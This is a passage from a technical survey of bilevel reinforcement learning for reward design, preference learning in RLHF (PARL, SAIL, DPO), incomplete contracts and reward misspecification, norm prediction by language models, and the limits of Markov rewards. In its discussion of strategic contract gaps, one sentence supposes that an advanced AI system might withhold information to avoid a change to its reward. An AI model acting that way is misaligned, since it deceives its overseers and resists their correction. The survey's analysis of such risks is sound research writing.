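Both derivatives on the right are simple to estimate. ∇_ν Q* is the expected discounted sum of ∇_ν r_ν along trajectories that start with that state and action and then follow π*. This ignores the change in the policy, because a small shift in an optimal policy has no first-order effect on its return. In the example, a unit increase in ν adds 1 to the value of careful work and p to the agent's overall value. The difference is 1 − p, which matches the result from the Hessian.

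This approach needs no PL condition. V* can be computed by repeated substitution into the equation it satisfies, and each substitution multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor γ. The paper uses this property to prove that V* is always differentiable, although the agent's problem is not convex.

The paper derives three algorithms from the formula. M-SoBiRL is for a principal who knows the transition probabilities. It starts each round from the previous round's solution, so it needs only a fixed number of inner steps per round. SoBiRL works without the transition probabilities, and the analysis of Stoc-SoBiRL also accounts for sampling noise. Stoc-SoBiRL needs roughly 1/ε^1.5 rounds and 1/ε^3.5 samples to bring the average squared hypergradient down to ε. These guarantees apply to finite sets of states and actions, with a separate probability for every action in every state.

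A neural network that controls a robot with continuous movements may be unable to represent the exact softmax policy. Saxena and colleagues address this case with Approximate Hypergradient Optimization (AHO). AHO treats the gradient of the reward as a reward, learns its discounted sum with a version of Q-learning, and substitutes the result for the exact derivatives. The error in the resulting hypergradient depends on how poorly the network fits the softmax policy. More samples do not remove this error, but a more flexible network can reduce it.

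Apart from that error, AHO needs about 1/ε rounds and 1/ε² samples. The previous best sample count was about 1/ε³, from a 2025 method by Gaur and colleagues. That method's gradient formula contains a small number σ that introduces an error of order σ², while sampling adds an error of order 1/(σ²B) with B samples. Reducing both errors to ε requires setting σ² near ε and using about 1/ε² samples in each of 1/ε rounds, a trade-off that AHO avoids.

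Gaur and colleagues also assume that the principal's objective satisfies the PL condition. If it does, every reward with a zero hypergradient is optimal, so traps like the one at ν ≈ 0.002 cannot occur. Saxena and colleagues drop this assumption, so their method applies more widely but may stop in such a trap.

### Agents the principal does not train

The methods so far suit a designer who trains the agent herself. A government choosing tax rates can watch what households do but has no access to their learning. *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment* (Thoma, Pasztor et al., 2024) introduces an algorithm for this situation called HPGD (Hyper Policy Gradient Descent). The setting can include circumstances that nobody controls, such as the weather, and many agents with different preferences. The principal chooses ν to do well on average over all of these. Her choice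 can affect the transition probabilities as well as the rewards.

HPGD uses the softmax formula too, but takes its trajectories from the agents' actual behaviour. The agents can learn by any method that brings their policies close enough to the best response. Thoma and colleagues show that several standard algorithms, including Q-learning, meet this condition.

The principal does not always need to know the agent's own rewards. Suppose she adds a bonus ν for careful work but does not know how much the agent gets for being fast. She can observe p, how often the agent is careful, and use it to compute p(1 − p) − 0.2ν, because only the bonus depends on ν. She must also know the softmax temperature. If it is 0.1 and she assumes 1, she underestimates the agent's response by a factor of ten. She needs more information if ν changes the transition probabilities, as an income tax does, since the formula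 then includes the agent's expected future return. The theory does not cover agents that do not choose by softmax.

HPGD's error comes from running too few rounds, from agents that are not quite optimal, and from noise, which a smaller step size reduces. If the step size and the agents' error both shrink in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, so does the average squared hypergradient. Halving it therefore takes four times as many rounds. PPA-BRL needs twice as many, but its guarantee does not cover sampling noise.

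A principal who does control the agent's training can greatly reduce the number of training steps. Training an agent by Q-learning until its squared policy error is about 2^−K takes on the order of K·2^K steps. Thoma and colleagues propose using mostly short training runs and an occasional long one. The long run shows how much the extra training changes the hypergradient, and the method weights this correction to compensate for how rarely long runs occur. The estimate is then the same on average as if every run were long, but the expected number of steps falls to the order of K². With K = 10, and ignoring constants, that is 100 steps instead of 10,240. However, the variance of the estimate grows in proportion to K.

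### Putting a price on the agent's shortfall

A penalty method avoids differentiating the agent's best response. The principal chooses the reward parameters and the agent's policy together, as if she controlled both, and subtracts a penalty from her objective when the policy is not optimal for the agent. *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* develops two such penalties. The value penalty is the return the agent gives up by not using its best policy. The Bellman penalty uses the Bellman error, which measures how far the policy is from satisfying a consistency condition that optimal policies meet.

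The strictly maximising agent shows what this can achieve. With a value penalty of weight w, the principal maximises

p − 0.1ν² − w·(max(1, ν) − (1 − p) − pν).

If w is above 0.2, the best solution is p = 1 and ν = 1, with no shortfall and a score of 0.9. The penalty method therefore finds the best reward here, where the hypergradient is useless. If w is only 0.1, the solution is p = 1 and ν = 0.5. This solution fails because a real agent offered 0.5 for careful work would work fast instead.

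If the penalty is too heavy, with w above 1, a gradient search that starts at ν = 0 and p = 0 stays there, because any careful work increases the penalty by more than it increases the score. The right weight is easy to find here but not in a large problem. In theory, the weight should be of order 1/δ with the value penalty, or 1/√δ with the Bellman error, to keep the agent's shortfall below δ.

The solution at ν = 1 also breaks the tie in the principal's favour, because the method chooses the policy for her. With an actual agent, she would have to offer slightly more than 1.

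Penalty methods use only first derivatives. The 2024 paper also extends the idea to two agents in a zero-sum game, where one's gain is the other's loss. Neither softmax formula above covers that case.

The table compares the guarantees. The last column gives the approximate number of rounds needed to reduce the average squared gradient to ε, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | What it needs | Rounds |
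|---|---|---|
| PPA-BRL | Unique best response, PL condition, inverse Hessian, exact averages | 1/ε |
| Penalty method | Finite states and actions, a large enough weight w | w/ε |
| HPGD | Finite states and actions, entropy bonus, trajectories from near-optimal agents | 1/ε² |
| SoBiRL | Finite states and actions, entropy bonus, exact averages | 1/ε |
| Stoc-SoBiRL | Finite states and actions, entropy bonus | 1/ε^1.5 |
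| AHO | Entropy bonus, a policy class close to softmax | 1/ε |

The figure for the penalty method looks better than it is, because w has to grow as ε shrinks. According to *Bilevel reinforcement learning via the development of hyper-gradient without lower-level convexity*, w must be at least of order 1/√ε, which makes the total 1/ε^1.5. All six methods are guaranteed to reach a point where the gradient is small, but not to find the best reward.

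### Experiments

Besides the grid world, Chakraborty and colleagues tested PPA-BRL on CartPole, using the pole's reference angle as the reward parameter. The angle settled at the stable position from every starting point, but neither test compared the algorithm with other methods.

Thoma and colleagues made such a comparison in a grid of four connected rooms. An agent starts in one room and has to reach one of two equally likely goals. A third of its moves go in a random direction. The principal can attach penalties of up to 0.2 to cells in the grid. She wants the agent to pass through a marked cell while using as little penalty as possible. For one goal, the shortest route runs through the room with the marked cell, so small penalties are enough. For the other, she has to block the shortest route completely.

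They compared HPGD with two other methods. Adaptive Model Design (AMD), an earlier method, computes the exact hypergradient from full knowledge of the agent's problem. A zeroth-order method estimates the hypergradient from the principal's scores alone. The table shows the principal's average score over ten runs, for three temperatures and three values of β, the weight on the cost of the penalties.

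| Temperature | β | HPGD | AMD | Zeroth-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| 0.001 | 3 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | 5 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 0.003 | 1 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 0.003 | 3 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 0.003 | 5 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 1.17 | 1.28 | 1.15 |
| 0.005 | 3 | 1.01 | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| 0.005 | 5 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.79 |

HPGD performed much better than the other methods in two settings. In the first row, the other methods stopped at a local optimum, using only 38% and 26% of the available penalty, which was enough to steer the agent towards one goal but not the other. HPGD escaped after about 5,000 rounds and used the full penalty. Thoma and colleagues attribute this to the noise in its estimates, which can push the search out of a local optimum where an exact method would stay. In five other settings AMD did better, by around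 10% at the highest temperature. Exact derivatives therefore help when no local optimum is in the way, but AMD needs information about the agent that a principal often lacks.

The same paper tested a tax problem with three goods and two equally large groups of households with different tastes. HPGD raised social welfare by about 25%, and the zeroth-order method reached about the same level more slowly. The two methods set different taxes. HPGD set a low tax on the good that households liked best on average and a higher one on the good they liked least, while the zeroth-order method hardly distinguished between goods. In this model at least, quite different tax systems can be almost equally good by the government's own measure, so the tax rates an algorithm finds are not necessarily the only sensible ones.

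The SoBiRL paper has the broadest comparison, with three Atari games and three simulated robots. The methods learn a reward from comparisons of 3,000 pairs of trajectories, without access to the true reward, and the researchers then score the trained policy by the true reward. "Alternating" is a 2017 method that switches between fitting the reward and training the policy, without a hypergradient. SAC is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that trains on the true reward instead.

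| Method | BeamRider | Seaquest | SpaceInvaders | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoBiRL | 8,460 | 747 | 596 | 4,284 | 2,996 | 2,812 |
| HPGD | 7,504 | 728 | 602 | 3,976 | 2,488 | 2,803 |
| Penalty method | 6,798 | 651 | 554 | 4,023 | 2,258 | 2,799 |
| Alternating | 6,125 | 562 | 484 | 3,467 | 2,389 | 2,456 |
| SAC, true reward | 9,780 | 891 | 784 | 5,770 | 4,553 | 2,208 |

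SoBiRL has the highest average among the methods that learn a reward on five of the six tasks, but some of its leads are small compared with the variation between the five runs. On Hopper, for example, three methods are within 14 points of each other and the standard deviations exceed 150. All three two-level methods beat the alternating one on almost every task, which is better evidence that accounting for the agent's response helps. On every task except Hopper, SoBiRL scores between 66% and 87% of what SAC does, although the paper describes the two as on a par.

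On BeamRider, the alternating method's reward model predicted about 85% of the preferences correctly. SoBiRL's predicted about 54%, barely above chance, but its policy scored 38% higher in the game. The paper attributes the higher score to the hypergradient, which also searches for rewards that lead to better policies, while the alternating method only fits the preferences. That may be right, and a reward can work well for training an agent without accurately describing what the principal wants. But the upper-level objective in this experiment was to predict preferences, and a method that did this well would presumably get more than 54% right. It is therefore hard to credit the higher game score to a better solution of the upper-level problem.

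## Learning the reward from human comparisons

A principal who can't write down a score for behaviour may still know which of two behaviours she prefers. For example, someone with no formula for good walking can usually tell which of two clips shows a simulated robot walking better. *PARL* links this to the economic idea of revealed preferences, that people often don't know what they prefer until they have examples to compare. Her choices can replace the score U if they can be turned into rewards.

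### The Bradley-Terry model

Most methods use a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Let R(τ) be the total reward of a trajectory τ under the current reward parameters ν. The probability that the principal prefers τ₀ to τ₁ is then

P_ν(τ₀ ≻ τ₁) = e^R(τ₀) / (e^R(τ₀) + e^R(τ₁)).

This equals σ(R(τ₀) − R(τ₁)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) as before, so the probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If careful work has a reward of 3 and fast work a reward of 1, the principal prefers the careful work 88% of the time. If the two rewards are equal, she picks at random.

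Fitting a reward reverses this calculation. Suppose she chose careful work in 88 of 100 comparisons. The log-likelihood of a gap d is 88·log σ(d) + 12·log σ(−d), which is highest at d = log(88/12), or about 2. If the reward is a neural network, gradient ascent adjusts its weights to increase the same kind of sum over many different pairs.

Rewards of 103 and 101 would fit these choices just as well as 3 and 1. For language models, *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) notes that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to the reward doesn't change the predicted preferences. This is mostly harmless, because it doesn't change which answer to a prompt is best.

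Large reward gaps are harder to estimate. A gap of 5 and a gap of 6 differ only in how often the principal picks the worse trajectory, about once in 150 comparisons for the first and once in 400 for the second, so telling them apart takes many comparisons. The number of comparisons an algorithm needs can grow exponentially with the largest possible reward, which is the problem that the title of *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) refers to.

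### The usual loop

*PARL* describes RLHF as a loop with three steps.

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Let the policy produce trajectories, and ask people to compare pairs of them.
3. Fit the reward to their answers, then return to step 1.

In principal-agent terms, the reward model is the contract. A fitting procedure infers it from the principal's choices between finished pieces of work, and she never writes it herself. The policy is then trained to maximize the inferred reward, so a mistake in the inference gives it an incentive to do the wrong thing.

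Language model developers often go through the steps only once. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this offline RLHF, which uses comparisons collected in advance, and contrasts it with online RLHF, which collects new comparisons during training. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* that the prevailing methods are mostly offline and use answers the model generated before this stage of training. As the policy changes during training, its answers may become unlike any that people compared, and the reward model then has to extrapolate.

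### Comparisons that depend on the reward

In the online loop, the current reward determines the policy, and the policy determines which trajectories people see, so the comparisons depend on the reward parameters ν. *PARL* argues that the usual third step optimises the wrong objective because it treats the comparisons as a fixed dataset.

For example, suppose the reward model can only be ν times a robot's speed, but the principal likes a moderate speed best. If ν is positive, the robot runs near its top speed. The principal then prefers the slower of any two clips, so the next fit makes ν negative. Now the robot barely moves, so she prefers the faster clip, and ν becomes positive again. If each fit uses only the latest comparisons, ν keeps changing sign.

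*PARL* instead chooses ν to maximise

G(ν, θ*(ν)) = E[y·log P_ν(τ₀ ≻ τ₁) + (1 − y)·log P_ν(τ₁ ≻ τ₀)],

where y is 1 if the principal prefers τ₀ and 0 if she prefers τ₁. Both trajectories come from the best response θ*(ν). This objective judges each ν on the behaviour that it produces itself. In the speed example, every positive or negative ν predicts the principal's choices worse than a coin toss would, so the best value is zero. If the robot then tries all speeds equally often, its average speed is about right. Keeping the old comparisons would also stop the swings, without a second level.

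Write f for the expression in square brackets, which is the log-likelihood of one answer. The gradient of the objective has two terms:

∇_ν G = E[∇_ν f] + E[f · (∇_ν log P(τ₀) + ∇_ν log P(τ₁))].

P(τ) is again the probability of τ under the trained policy. The first term is the usual fit, which improves the predictions for the current pairs. The second, extra term changes which pairs the policy produces. Computing it requires the derivative of the trained policy, as in the general hypergradient. The log-likelihood f is always negative, and most negative for answers that the reward model predicted badly, so the extra term moves ν towards rewards whose policies produce fewer badly predicted pairs.

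The speed example depends on a reward model that cannot represent what the principal wants. If the model can represent it and her choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the true reward gives the highest expected log-likelihood for any set of pairs. The source of the pairs then affects how quickly she can learn the reward but doesn't bias the usual fit, which raises the question of what the extra term adds.

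### Better predictions or easier pairs

G can rise because the reward has become more accurate, or because the policy now produces pairs that are easier to predict. We can test whether the objective distinguishes these two causes by using the fast-or-careful agent at a temperature of 1, with rewards of 1 and ν. Suppose the true gap is 2, so the principal prefers careful work to fast work 88% of the time. For each comparison, the policy produces two pieces of work independently. If both are fast or both are careful, she picks at random.

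| | Gap ν − 1 | Careful work | Mixed pairs | Average log-likelihood, mixed pairs | Average log-likelihood, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | 0 | 50% | 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Maximum of the two-level objective | 1.1 | 75% | 38% | −0.42 | −0.59 |
| True reward | 2 | 88% | 21% | −0.37 | −0.62 |

The true reward makes the best predictions on mixed pairs, the only ones that carry information about the human's preferences. But it also makes the agent careful most of the time, so most pairs are identical and she chooses between them at random. A reward gap of 1.1 predicts worse on mixed pairs but scores higher overall because its policy produces more mixed pairs. At the true reward, the first term of the gradient is zero and the extra term is about −0.05, so the principal would move away from the true reward.

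The distortion is worse for an agent that optimises harder. At a temperature of 0.1, an agent trained on the true reward is almost always careful, but the two-level objective is highest at a gap of about 0.15, where the agent is careful only 82% of the time.

Discarding identical pairs would solve the problem in this example, but not if the agent could be careful in two different and equally good ways. Comparisons between those two would also be coin tosses, and a better-behaved agent would produce more such comparisons. So *PARL*'s objective does not separate the reward model's accuracy from the predictability of the comparisons. When the feedback consists of comparisons, the upper level scores the reward model's predictions, whereas the general two-level problem scores the agent's behaviour.

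Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learning system's data caused by the system's own outputs. Any online method causes some of it, because it trains the policy that supplies the next comparisons. The extra term also pushes the reward-fitting step toward causing shifts that make its predictions look better.

One remedy is to subtract from each pair's log-likelihood the best value any model could achieve for that pair. Pairs that the human decides at random would then carry no penalty, and no reward could score higher than the true one. But the principal would have to estimate that best value, for example by asking about the same pair several times. A simpler safeguard is to measure the reward's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs and judge the policy separately.

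### Experiments on simulated robots

*PARL* tests its algorithm, A-PARL, on three tasks and compares it with two baselines. In Walker, a two-legged robot has to move forward quickly without falling. In DoorOpen and ButtonPress, a robot arm has to open a door or press a button that appears in a random position. The first baseline, PEBBLE, from 2021, uses the ordinary loop with unsupervised pre-training and relabels its past experience whenever the reward changes. The second adds SURF, a 2022 technique that gets more training data from a small number of comparisons by altering recorded clips and using the reward model to label more pairs. An "oracle" agent trains directly on the true reward.

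Averaged over five random seeds, A-PARL came close to the oracle's performance sooner than either baseline and needed up to 63% fewer samples to solve a task. After 500,000 steps of DoorOpen, its arm opened the door while PEBBLE's got stuck. The researchers measured performance by the true reward, which the learning algorithm never saw. Easier comparisons alone can't produce an improvement on this measure, so the result is good evidence that the method improved behaviour on these tasks.

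There are three reasons for caution about the size of the gain. Five seeds are few for tasks like these. The researchers limited SURF's altered clips and self-labelled pairs to keep the comparison fair, and they acknowledge that more and better ones could improve SURF significantly. They also used first-order approximations instead of the full calculation, so the experiments do not test the exact gradient.

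It is also unclear why the method helped. In the fast-or-careful example, the two-level objective produces almost twice the share of mixed pairs that the true reward does. Early in training, when the reward model is still inaccurate, this extra variety could speed up learning even though the objective is biased in the long run. Turning off the extra term partway through training could test this conjecture.

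*Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* tests almost the same objective on Atari games, using a penalty in place of the hypergradient, and compares this method with the original RLHF method of 2017. On Seaquest, the two methods ended at a similar level, but the 2017 method was less stable. On BeamRider and MsPacman, the penalty method did better and came close to an agent trained on the true score.

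The judges in both studies were computer programs that based their answers on the true reward. *PARL*'s simulated teachers could choose partly at random, give more weight to the end of a clip, or make mistakes. The basic formula is again Bradley-Terry, with the rewards multiplied by a factor β. A teacher with a very large β always picks the better clip, while one with β = 0 guesses.

These imperfections are deviations from a single known standard. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that human judgements vary with culture, expertise, fatigue, instructions and interface design, and that some tasks have no single correct preference. For example, one user may like a detailed answer that another finds too long. If two equally large groups of users have opposite preferences of equal strength, the pooled choices split evenly and the fitted reward gap between the answers is zero. The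 reward model would then represent users as indifferent, although each of them has a preference. People may also favour longer answers merely because they look more helpful. Tests with a simulated teacher that has one true reward cannot show whether a method handles either problem.

### Two-level learning for language models

The two-level problem is simpler for a language model that gives one answer to each prompt. Let β now be the weight on the penalty for drifting from the starting policy π₀. The best response is the same as in the example of the political prompt, with reward/β in the exponent. Solving for the reward gives

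r(x, a) = β·log(π(a | x)/π₀(a | x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt x,

where π(a | x) is the trained model's probability of answer a. The last term cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. A designer can therefore replace the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula with this expression and train the policy directly, which removes the lower level. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, does this with a fixed dataset. As *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* shows, the two-level objective reduces to the same formula in this case, except that the answers come from the current policy.

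Self-Improving Alignment (SAIL), from 2024, uses that version. It maximises

J(θ) = E[log σ(β·log(π_θ(a₊ | x)/π₀(a₊ | x)) − β·log(π_θ(a₋ | x)/π₀(a₋ | x)))],

where a₊ is the answer people prefer, a₋ is the other one, and both come from the policy π_θ that is being trained. The fast-or-careful agent is a special case with two answers, a β of 1 and a starting policy that chooses them equally often. J is then identical to the objective in the table, so SAIL also prefers a gap of 1.1 to the true gap of 2. DPO would recover the true gap from enough mixed pairs, because its dataset does not change with the policy.

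Wu and colleagues examined a different weakness of SAIL, the shape of its objective. They proved that J is strongly concave, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere and has a single peak, but only close to the starting policy. The proof lets the policy's parameters move a distance B from the start, where β·B must stay below about 0.174. Under the paper's assumptions, the gap in implied reward between two answers is then at most 0.35, so the model can never predict a preference with more than 59% confidence. The proof therefore doesn't cover a model that has learned anything definite about what people want.

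Their remedy, SAIL-RevKL, adds a second penalty on the distance from a fixed reference policy, usually the starting one. With enough weight, this penalty makes the objective strongly concave throughout a larger region that the designer chooses in advance. The method then needs roughly 1/ε samples, up to a logarithmic factor, to come within ε of the best value in that region. Wu and colleagues give a figure of about 1/ε³ samples for *PARL* and the original SAIL, and only for reaching a point where the gradient is small.

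However, the faster rate applies to a different objective. In the fast-or-careful example, a penalty for leaving the starting policy lowers the gap below 1.1, further from the true value. The theory also assumes that the policy's features stay fixed, which for a language model means training only the last layer. Wu and colleagues tested both this case and more usual fine-tuning, and report that SAIL-RevKL outperformed plain SAIL on language models and simulated robots. These results support adding the penalty, but a comparison between two versions of SAIL cannot show whether the two-level objective is better than simply refitting the reward to fresh comparisons.

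Other recent work on online RLHF keeps that simpler loop and focuses on choosing informative comparisons. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, the current policy generates new answers in each round, and the algorithm then updates the reward and the policy. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) encourages the policy to give more diverse answers, so that people compare some that the reward model has not yet learned to judge. It measures success by regret, which is how far the policy falls short of one that is optimal under the true reward, so a policy does not reduce its regret by making people's choices easier to predict.

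## Why a principal's broader goals do not fit in a reward function

A reward fitted to people's comparisons is based on the situations they compared, and one written by hand is based on the situations its designer thought of. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers should expect gaps in both, because contracts have the same gaps even when experienced lawyers write them.

### Incomplete contracts and incomplete rewards

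In economic theory, a complete contingent contract sets the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. If a court could enforce it, the agent would have the right incentives in all circumstances. Nobody manages to write such a contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The promise looks complete, but the parties don't intend the seller to deliver after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or the buyer to pay for rotten peas.

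A reward function resembles a complete contract in that it assigns a number to every combination of state and action, but the numbers are only reliable for the combinations the designer had in mind. A gap in a reward function can be worse than a gap in a contract, because a reward function that omits breakages still assigns them a definite value of zero, while the parties to a contract with no clause about rotten peas can argue about what they meant.

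Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield collect the reasons economists give for incomplete contracts and look for a counterpart to each in reward design. People who write contracts can't foresee everything, and neither can designers. Contract writers also leave out some cases they could foresee, because agreeing on a clause takes time. If an event has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening and would cost $5,000, a clause that prevents the loss is worth 50 cents. Designers face the same trade-off, but covering a rare event is worth more in software that runs in many places, because an event with that probability happens about 100 times in a million uses.

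Contracts also leave out things that a court could not check. An employer may want her staff to be considerate, but she would struggle to prove that someone was not. Similarly, reward functions leave out goals that nobody knows how to turn into a reward a system can learn from. For example, a designer can reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but rewarding it for making room for other drivers is hard. Economists' multitask model implies that strong rewards for speed could then make the car less considerate. Learning rewards from human comparisons has since made some such qualities easier to reward.

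Parties to a contract may leave some gaps deliberately because they expect to know more later. They may plan to renegotiate, or leave a question to a court that will have better information when a dispute arises. Designers likewise release a system and revise its reward function as problems appear, at the risk of harm in the meantime. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also list completion by a third party as a parallel, but they don't identify who would fill the gaps in a reward function as a court does in a contract.

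Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find the parallel between contracts and reward functions weakest where people leave gaps in a contract for strategic reasons. A seller may avoid asking for a clause about late delivery because the request would reveal that he expects to be late. Designers don't bargain with machines over rewards, so this does not carry over directly. They suggest two looser counterparts. Designers sometimes hide from a learning system which training examples come from a simulator, so that what it learns also works in the real world. And an advanced system that predicted a change to its reward might withhold information in order to keep the reward it has.

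They conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, and that designers should look for the best incomplete reward instead of trying to write a complete one. Their reasons support the claim that gaps are common, but don't show how much damage the gaps do. Many incomplete contracts work well.

One explanation economists offer is that someone has the authority to decide whatever the contract leaves open. Joint profit is highest when this authority belongs to the party whose decisions outside the contract affect profit most. Sometimes the best solution is to sell the firm to the agent, who then bears all the consequences. For an AI system, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield interpret this as a reward that depends on the wider results of its work. The reward for a system that tags photographs on a social network might include the network's size, its advertising revenue and bad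 publicity. An offensive tag could then lower the reward even if nobody had thought to forbid it. But these measures respond slowly and depend on many other things, so the effect of one tag would be hard to detect.

### The box and the vase

Law and custom also supply terms that a contract leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate this with an example from Amodei and colleagues (2016). A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, with a reward for each box. When it starts work, a vase of water is standing on its route. Its reward doesn't cover vases, so it takes no care to avoid this one. A human worker paid a fixed sum per box walks around the vase, even though her contract doesn't mention vases either.

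The worker avoids breaking the vase because her contract includes an implied term that penalises breaking it. Her employer might charge her for the damage or dismiss her, other employers might hear about it, and she would probably feel guilty or incompetent. Both sides know this when they agree to the contract, so the employer doesn't need to list everything in the building that she must not break. The worker can rely on the same customs to protect her from unreasonable demands, such as finishing the job after her employer has locked her out.

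A designer could give the robot a general penalty for disturbing its surroundings, but moving boxes is also a disturbance. Whether it is wrong to break the vase also depends on the circumstances. Few people would care about the vase if the boxes held medical equipment that injured people urgently needed. But the patients would care a great deal if the vase were sacred and they believed that breaking it would harm their recovery.

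Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want the robot to learn to predict which actions the surrounding community would judge to be wrong, rather than have a particular set of norms built in. The robot would then penalize those actions when choosing what to do, much as guilt and shame do in people. The two regard this as a different task from learning preferences, because a norm is a lasting pattern of behaviour in a group rather than something that belongs to one person. A robot that learned only its owner's preferences might find out that she doesn't mind noise at night, but not that her neighbours would blame her for it.

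The penalty for breaking the vase also has to be large enough to change what the robot does. Suppose each box earns a reward of 1, the straight route takes 8 seconds per box and the detour takes 10. In an hour the robot moves 450 boxes by the straight route and 360 by the detour, so it will avoid the vase only if the penalty is more than 90. For a ten-hour shift, the penalty would have to exceed 900. A worker paid by the box would also lose income by taking the detour, but if she stood to lose that much, she would probably move the vase or ask her employer what to do.

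### What language models know about unwritten terms

In 2018 it was unclear how a robot could learn such norms. Developers have since trained language models on enormous amounts of text, much of which describes how people behave and what others think of it. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) tested how much these models had learned about everyday manners in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*. They combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations into 555 cases, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. Each of 555 Americans rated 50 of the cases from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). GPT-4.5 then estimated the average rating for every case, and its estimates were closer to the averages than any participant's ratings were. In a second round, Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate than 98.7% of the participants, GPT-5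 more accurate than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 more accurate than 96.0%.

The comparison favours the models, because they estimated the average while the participants gave their own ratings. Someone who doesn't mind phone calls on buses, but knows that most people do, counts as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues reply that people rating appropriateness mostly report what society accepts. GPT-4.5 still made some large errors. It estimated 2.7 for reading in church, which people rated 6.4, and 7.4 for kissing at the movies, which they rated 4.6. Different models also tended to make similar errors, so checking one model against another would not reliably catch mistakes.

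The participants were all from the United States, so the results may not extend to other cultures. Stańczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, note that models trained mainly on Western text mostly reflect Western values. They also point out that, because norms change, a model trained mainly on pre-pandemic text might treat remote work as unprofessional.

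Contracts provide a more direct test of whether models can supply missing terms. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) removed a negotiated term from real contracts and asked people and language models to predict it. People without legal training succeeded about half the time, twice the rate of chance. Experienced lawyers succeeded 59% of the time and language models 88%. The models were almost always right when the missing term was commercially normal. When the term was unusual, they were right only about 60% of the time, but still did better than any group of people.

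These results suggest that a principal with ordinary wishes can leave much unwritten. If her wishes are unusual, she needs to write them down, but she may not realise they are unusual. The study also used terms the parties had considered and agreed on, whereas real gaps often concern matters nobody considered. Arbel and Hoffman argue that models could probably predict many of those terms too, but the experiment cannot confirm this because there is no original term to compare with the prediction.

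A model that can predict an unwritten term may still fail to act on it. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, gave 16 models simple requests on a simulated iPhone, each with unstated requirements that the model could discover by exploring the phone. For example, a user who asks an assistant to delete old documents to free up space does not want to lose active projects or files that have no backup. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the 205 scenarios and about 73% of the requirements in an average scenario. In the category closest to the vase example, which covers severe and irreversible harm, no model passed more than half of the scenarios. Models often failed because they acted without first checking things like the user's calendar or accessibility settings.

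The pass rates probably understate how well these models do in everyday use. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, who work at the data company Labelbox, kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed, and the models could not ask the user questions. Their main results don't include a human pass rate, so it is unclear how far the models fall short of people. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but later models in the test did not always score higher. GPT-5 passed 44.9% of the scenarios, while its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 passed 20.5% and 33.7%.

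Language models seem to have much of the predictive ability that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted, at least for familiar situations. Whether they weigh norm violations heavily enough depends on their training. A language model controlling the box robot might predict that people would object to a broken vase. But if its training rewards only boxes, it earns nothing for sparing the vase and gives up the reward for an extra 90 boxes an hour. The designer could add a penalty for actions that a language model predicts people would condemn, but she would still have to decide how large to make it.

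### A goal that no single reward can express

Even if the principal knows exactly which policies are acceptable, there may be no reward function that makes all of those policies optimal and no others. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves this for Markov rewards, which depend on the current state and action, and sometimes on the next state, but not on anything earlier.

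One goal of this kind is to take the same action in two states, whichever action it is. For example, a bank's software might receive loan applications alternately from districts A and B and have to approve or refuse each one. The bank wants the software to treat the districts alike, so it accepts the policies of approving everyone and refusing everyone, but not the two policies that approve one district and refuse the other.

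Let a₁ and a₂ be the rewards for approving and refusing an application from A, and b₁ and b₂ the same for B. A policy that takes action i in A and action j in B has the return

V(i, j) = aᵢ + γbⱼ + γ²aᵢ + γ³bⱼ + … = (aᵢ + γbⱼ)/(1 − γ²).

It follows that

V(1, 1) + V(2, 2) = V(1, 2) + V(2, 1),

because each side contains all four rewards once, with the same weights. If both acceptable policies are optimal, with a return of M, the left side is 2M. Neither policy on the right can have a return above M, so both must have a return of exactly M. Any reward that makes the two acceptable policies optimal therefore makes the two unacceptable ones optimal as well.

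The equation also means that the bank cannot give both acceptable policies higher returns than both unacceptable ones, even if it lets the two acceptable policies have different returns.

Abel and colleagues prove an equivalent result for an agent that must use each action in exactly one of two states. Swapping the names of the actions in one state turns one problem into the other. They also show that changing the transition probabilities or the discount factor does not help. If both actions are optimal in A and both are optimal in B, every combination is optimal, because the best action in one state does not depend on which optimal action the agent takes in the other. They give another example of an agent on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

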